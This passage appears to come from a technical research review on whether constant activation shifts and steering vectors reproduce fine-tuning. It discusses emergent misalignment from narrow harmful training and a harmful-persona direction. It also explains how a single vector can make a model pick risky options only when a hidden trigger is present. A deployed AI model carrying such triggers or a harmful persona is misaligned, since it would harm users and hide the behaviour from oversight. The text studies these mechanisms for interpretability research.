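Researchers have also looked for a constant shift behind emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Because the effect is broad, a single shift towards a harmful persona is a natural explanation. In support of this, Dunefsky found in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* that a vector trained to produce one piece of harmful code also made harmful answers to open-ended questions more likely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted activations in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and on prompts used to test for misalignment.

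Attempts to extract such a vector from a fine-tuned model have been less successful. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni trained LoRA adapters on single layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The adapters at two of the four layers they tried caused strong misalignment. To get a steering vector, they took each adapter's shifts on an unrelated task and averaged those most similar to the others.

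These vectors produced misaligned answers when added to the original model, but only after Pepe and Tipirneni multiplied them by 20 to 150, depending on the layer. The answers were less coherent at strengths that matched the fine-tuned model's misalignment. If the adapters had added nearly the same vector on every input, the average should have worked without being scaled up. The adapters may act more strongly on the questions that reveal misalignment than on the text used for the average, which could explain why it didn't. The average may also be a poor choice of constant, as it was for text rendering.

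Their results also show the weakness of the cosine test. At the last of the four layers, the adapter's shifts were very similar to one another, but neither the adapter nor the extracted vector caused any noticeable misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B that seems to represent a harmful persona. Removing it from a model fine-tuned on openly harmful data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. When they added the direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The direction is clearly involved, but it accounts for only part of the effect. Removing a direction subtracts an amount that varies with the input, so the drop from 21% to 10% isn't evidence for a constant shift.

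Experiments on emergent misalignment may also be sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently quick return to good behaviour largely to differences in the length of the training answers, and finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment.

### Which tasks favour constants

Constant shifts reproduce fine-tuning best when the original model can already do most of what a task requires and the same general change helps on nearly every input, as in reasoning through a mathematics problem before answering or drawing images that people like. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute, which can include things it rarely does. On 146 prompts that SD3.5-M usually failed, the original model drew the right objects 14.9% of the time, and constant shifts recovered 97.7%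 of the gain from training.

A model's score before fine-tuning does not, alone, reliably predict whether constant shifts will recover the full gain from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.3% on mathematics and Llama-3.1-8B at 3.9%, but constant shifts recovered the full gain only on Qwen. Qwen's low initial score may have reflected the format of its answers more than its ability.

Constants work less well when training adds information that the model lacks. Meral and colleagues tested this with DreamBooth, which uses supervised fine-tuning to teach an image model a new person or object from a few pictures. They invented six people, trained a LoRA on ten pictures of each, and fitted constants to the result. The constants recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, compared with 81% to 91% for a LoRA of the same size. For four existing DreamBooth models, the constants recovered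 73% to 95% of the gain in similarity to the subject, compared with 94% to 100% for a LoRA of the same size. The constants captured the general appearance but missed details, such as the painted face of a toy cat.

The same-size LoRA had no detectable advantage on the image models trained with reinforcement learning, so its advantage on DreamBooth probably reflects the task. But DreamBooth uses supervised training and teaches new subjects, and either difference could explain the result. Testing a supervised task that teaches nothing new would help separate these explanations. A hint comes from Adila and colleagues, who found that constant vectors nearly matched supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on several question-answering tasks but not on school mathematics.

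Behaviour that has to generalise from a narrow set of examples may also favour weight edits. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite. They then subtracted the second weight change from the first,

ΔW = ΔW₊ − ΔW₋

and added a multiple of the result to the model. They compared this with activation steering along the difference in average activations, using the same narrow training data.

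Weight steering worked better on sycophancy tests that differed from the training data, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. In another experiment, a model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's suggested answer was always right. In the test, the user was always wrong, and weight steering was again better at preventing the model from agreeing.

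The gap also appeared when the model was steered towards "evil" and asked about ethical choices. Activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions that the model answered directly. If the model reasoned first, activation steering more often led to a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

The clearest difference was in refusals. Fierro and Roger trained a model to answer school mathematics questions without ever refusing, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests written in the style of those questions again, using steering data that contained only openly harmful requests. Weight steering restored the refusals, but activation steering with the same data did not. Ordinary training on a mixture of the mathematics data and the steering data also generalised surprisingly well, so weight arithmetic was not necessary.

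The comparison does not establish that these tasks need input-dependent shifts, because the two methods differ in other ways too. Weight steering changes many layers through training, while the main activation method adds an average difference in activations. Given the results on image models, a loss from using an average is expected.

Fierro and Roger include two controls that bear on this question. All-layer activation steering removes the difference in the number of layers but still uses average activations. Bias-only weight steering keeps the training and the subtraction but leaves the matrices unchanged. If bias-only steering worked as well as full weight steering, changes to the matrices would not be needed to explain the gap. If it worked much worse, input dependence would become a more likely explanation, although a matrix also has many more parameters than a bias. The bias-only control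 is a clean test only if the trained biases belong to matrices that write to the residual stream.

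## How a constant shift can produce input-dependent behaviour

A bias adds the same vector on every input, but it can change the model's behaviour on some inputs and not others. The rest of the network is nonlinear, so the vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to.

Adding a constant to a ReLU unit's input can change its output by different amounts on different inputs. If the constant is 1, the output stays at 0 for an input of −3, rises from 0 to 0.5 for an input of −0.5, and rises from 2 to 3 for an input of 2. If the input is −0.5 on prompts that contain a certain phrase and −3 on all other prompts, the original unit is inactive on both kinds of prompt, but adding the constant makes it active only on prompts that contain the phrase.

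The softmax over next tokens has a similar effect. Adding 2 to one token's logit always multiplies that token's odds by e² (about 7.4), but the change in its probability depends on the token's initial probability.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 64.9% | 44.9 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

If a constant shift raises one token's logit by 2, a model that always picks the most probable token changes its choice only where that token was already within 2 of the top logit.

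This probably explains why the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B promotes "To" mainly at the start of an answer. On 1,000 mathematics prompts, its largest effects on the probabilities were concentrated at the first generated token. The vector acts at every position, but "To" usually has almost no chance of appearing in the middle of a sentence.

The constant still has some effect at later positions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the vector promotes "Step", adding that word to the end of the prompt improved accuracy under greedy decoding more than the vector did. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector helped less because it stays active after the first token and so disturbs the later steps.

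### How a shift changes on its way through the layers

If someone adds a vector v at an earlier layer, the layers after it respond to the shifted stream. At any later layer, the total change in the stream is

v + (changes in the outputs of the layers in between)

The skip connections carry v forward unchanged, while the second part generally varies from token to token.

Sinii and colleagues measured how quickly this variation builds up. They steered Qwen2.5-Math-7B at one layer, recorded the change in the stream at every later layer, and compared the direction of each token's change with the average direction. The cosine similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection. It then fell gradually, but stayed above 0.3 and rose again in the late layers. At a similarity of 0.8, about 36% of a change's squared length is perpendicular to the average direction, and at 0.3, about 91% is. A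 shift that starts identical for every token can therefore become mostly token-specific while keeping a common component. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, with the lowest similarity in the middle layers.

An early vector doesn't seem to turn into the vector that training finds at a later layer, since the propagated changes were nearly perpendicular to the later layers' own trained vectors. However, vectors from all layers but the last had similar average effects on the final stream, with pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's similarity to them was only about 0.21, so steering earlier in the network seems to improve accuracy in a different way from promoting "To" directly.

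Sample outputs are further evidence that the effect of a constant vector depends on context. A vector added just before the last block also promoted "To" at the start, but elsewhere it replaced "solution" with "calculations", or favoured a line break or a Python comment over continuing the sentence.

### One vector and a trigger phrase

The clearest example of a constant vector producing conditional behaviour is the hidden-trigger task of Wang and colleagues. The model had to choose the risky one of two options only when the prompt contained a trigger. They added the same trained vector at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, and the model chose correctly on almost 100% of new examples of the same kind.

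Wang and colleagues propose that the vector works through attention. Suppose the values at the trigger's tokens already point partly towards risky choices, but the last token normally attends to them only weakly. A vector that changes the last token's query to match the trigger's keys would make the model copy those values, but only when the trigger is present, because otherwise no key would match.

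A simplified example shows how this could produce both halves of the behaviour. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, one of which is the trigger, and the last token gives each of them 1% of its attention. The vector raises only the trigger's attention score, by 6, which increases the trigger's share to about 80%. The trigger's value would add 5 to the risky option's logit if it received all the attention, so at 80% it adds about 4. Suppose the same vector also lowers the risky option's logit by 2 on every prompt, through some other path. If the two options would otherwise be tied, the risky option leads by 2 when the trigger is present and trails by 2 when it is absent.

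To test the role of attention, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but replaced the last token's queries with those from the unsteered model. They did this in every layer from a given starting layer onward, and varied the starting layer. When they replaced the queries in all layers, the trigger no longer worked, so the changed queries are necessary for the behaviour.

The experiment doesn't show which tokens the changed queries attend to, or that the trigger's values push the model towards risk. Restoring every query at the last token would also disable any other mechanism that relies on redirected attention. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. A more specific test would restore only the attention to the trigger's tokens, or replace only their values.

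A constant shift doesn't always produce its effect by changing attention queries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that holding all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of refusal steering vectors in three models by an average of only 8.8%.

### How constants help an image model draw the requested words

The constants that Meral and colleagues fitted for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium help the model render whatever words the prompt requests. These constants contain no information about the prompt, so the frozen model must supply the words.

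This model keeps separate streams for text tokens, which come from the prompt, and image tokens, which represent patches of the noisy picture. In each attention layer, every token can attend to tokens in both streams. The model computes its output from the image stream, so a vector added to the text stream can affect the picture only when image tokens attend to text tokens.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the keys and values that one group of tokens reads from another with those the original model computes on the same noisy picture. They left everything else unchanged and ran the test on both the model with constants and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

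| Share of the reward gain that remains | Text rendering, constants | Text rendering, trained model | PickScore, constants | PickScore, trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image tokens read original text keys and values | 20.5% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| Text tokens read original text keys and values | 93.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Text tokens read original image keys and values | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% | at least 84.4% |

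Most of the gain disappeared when image tokens read the original text keys and values. Damage to the pictures from mixing two models' activations is unlikely to be the main reason, because the replacement in the last row also mixes activations and preserves most of the gain. The middle row suggests that the preference score also depends on changes that text tokens pass to one another before image tokens read them.

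A theorem in the same paper explains how a shared shift can have a different effect on each image token. Let m be the share of attention that an image token gives to text, t the average value it reads from text, and p the average value it reads from the picture. If every text key shifts by δ_K and every text value by δ_V, while the query q and the picture's keys and values stay the same, then

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δ_K/√d)

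change in output = (m′ − m)(t − p) + m′ δ_V

where m′ is the new share and d is the head's width. Adding one vector to all the keys would cancel in the softmax, but here only the text keys move, so attention can shift between the text and the picture.

Suppose two patches each give the text 20% of their attention. The exponential factor is 4 for the first patch's query, so the share of its attention that goes to the text rises to 50%. The second patch's query is perpendicular to δ_K, so its share stays at 20%. The first patch now copies more from the text, and what it copies depends on the prompt, because t carries information about the word the prompt asks for on a sign, such as "OPEN" or "CLOSED". The formula is a simplification, since normalisation in the real model makes the key and value shifts differ somewhat between tokens.

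The video model Wan2.1 has attention layers in which image tokens attend only to text, so a shift shared by all the keys should cancel there. Consistent with this, Meral and colleagues found that adding a constant to the input of those keys recovered none of the reward gain.

It also matters where the constants are added. Leaving them out of the last eight of the 24 blocks preserved 99% of the full set's gain in text rendering and 81% of its gain in PickScore. This is consistent with the idea that a constant needs later blocks to turn it into something specific to the prompt.

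### What conditional behaviour says about the edit

The trigger experiment shows that when a fine-tuned model misbehaves only in the presence of a trigger, there may be no weight change that detects the trigger. The original network may already represent the trigger, and the edit may only make later layers act on it. Checking this requires measuring the edit itself, for example by comparing the shifts it causes with and without the trigger, or by replacing them with a constant and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

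Wang and colleagues added their vector only at the last token, whereas a bias would also shift the trigger's own tokens, and with them the keys and values that the proposed mechanism relies on. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that a bias could have learned the same trigger. The ReLU example shows that a bias can produce conditional behaviour in principle, and in the image model, constants shared by all tokens of a stream had prompt-specific effects.

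Conversely, if a constant shift matches a trained model's behaviour, it doesn't follow that the two share a computation. Meral and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the trained model needs their vectors. Vectors fitted only to the image stream recovered 91.4% of the gain in text rendering and 84.9% of the gain in PickScore, even though text-stream vectors account for most of the gain in the full set. Recovering the gain therefore doesn't identify where the trained model makes its changes.

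Their other experiments provide better evidence of a shared route. The constants and the trained weights both lost most of their gain under the same replacement. The model trained for text rendering kept 95.2% of its gain when its image tokens read text keys and values from the original model with the text-rendering constants, but only 44.0% with the PickScore constants. The trained model can therefore use the text keys and values produced with the text-rendering constants almost as well as its own.

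### Same answer, different activations

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) directly tests whether successful steering recreates the activation a model has when it performs a task naturally. The natural activations came from prompts with worked examples, so the results concern prompting rather than fine-tuning, but the question about matching outputs is the same.

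Shih and colleagues gave a model prompts that each contained ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. They also made a second version of each prompt with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". They tried to make the model answer correctly on the shuffled version by changing the activation at the last token. They used a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of a few attention heads on correct prompts. For comparison, they copied in the activation from the correct version of the same prompt, either at one layer or at that layer and every later one.

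The scores measure how far each change moved the log-probabilities towards the correct answer and away from an alternative, with copying at all the remaining layers set as 100%.

| Change at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural activation, all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
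| Steering vector, usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural activation also had almost no effect at that layer, so the vector can't have worked by restoring it.

The one-layer replacement may have failed because the edits were at block 7 or 8, where the last token may not yet have gathered much information about the task. Later layers could also read the shuffled examples again and undo the change. Shih and colleagues accept that the model may represent the task at other tokens or build the representation later. They tested only one task and one layer per model, and they chose that layer because steering worked well there.

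In further tests, Shih and colleagues found no sign that the vector quickly triggers a lasting task representation. When they added the vector and subtracted it some layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network. The vector also didn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer". When the prompt assigned new labels to the answers, the unsteered models mostly followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't switch to match them.

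*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves the related result that, under its assumptions, a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt could produce. The theorem only rules out exact equality, so a tiny shift could satisfy it and still leave the activation extremely close to a natural one. The lengths that Shih and colleagues measured are therefore more informative about how unusual steering is.

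For another edit in their paper, there is good evidence that the model uses the new value as intended. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then, without changing the text, they edited the activation at one written state to flip one bit that it encoded. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. For a given state, the edit adds the same vector whatever the next move is, so it is another constant shift whose effect depends on the input.

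A function vector for the first set of rules produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new examples, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the successful state edit used. So two interventions with fairly similar success rates can change the activations in largely different ways.

### What a constant still can't do

A constant shift changes the activation that enters the later layers, but leaves the functions those layers compute unchanged. For a ReLU unit with row w, adding v to the input x gives

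φ(w·(x + v)) = φ(w·x + w·v)

The constant v changes the unit's threshold through w·v, but it can't change the direction w that the unit responds to. If w = (1, 0), the unit gives the same output for inputs (1, 2) and (1, 5) whatever v is. A weight edit can change w to (1, 1), so that the unit distinguishes them.

Attention has the same limitation. In the proposed trigger mechanism, a constant added to the last token's query can make that token attend to the trigger only if the trigger's keys already differ from the other keys. A constant can only select among responses that the frozen network already computes for some activation. This fits the results on new subjects, where constants reproduced a toy cat's general appearance but missed its painted face.

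The available responses can include many that the original model never uses. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies an extreme case where the weights are random and training changes only the biases. A sufficiently negative bias switches a ReLU unit off over any bounded range of inputs, so training can determine which random units stay active. With enough units, training the biases can do far more than slightly adjust the network's existing behaviour.

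A steering vector is less flexible than a separate bias for each unit. In GPT-2 small, a vector added to an MLP's normalised input has 768 numbers, but the MLP has 3,072 units. The vector shifts each unit's threshold by an amount that depends on that unit's fixed row of the up-projection, so it can't shift every threshold independently.
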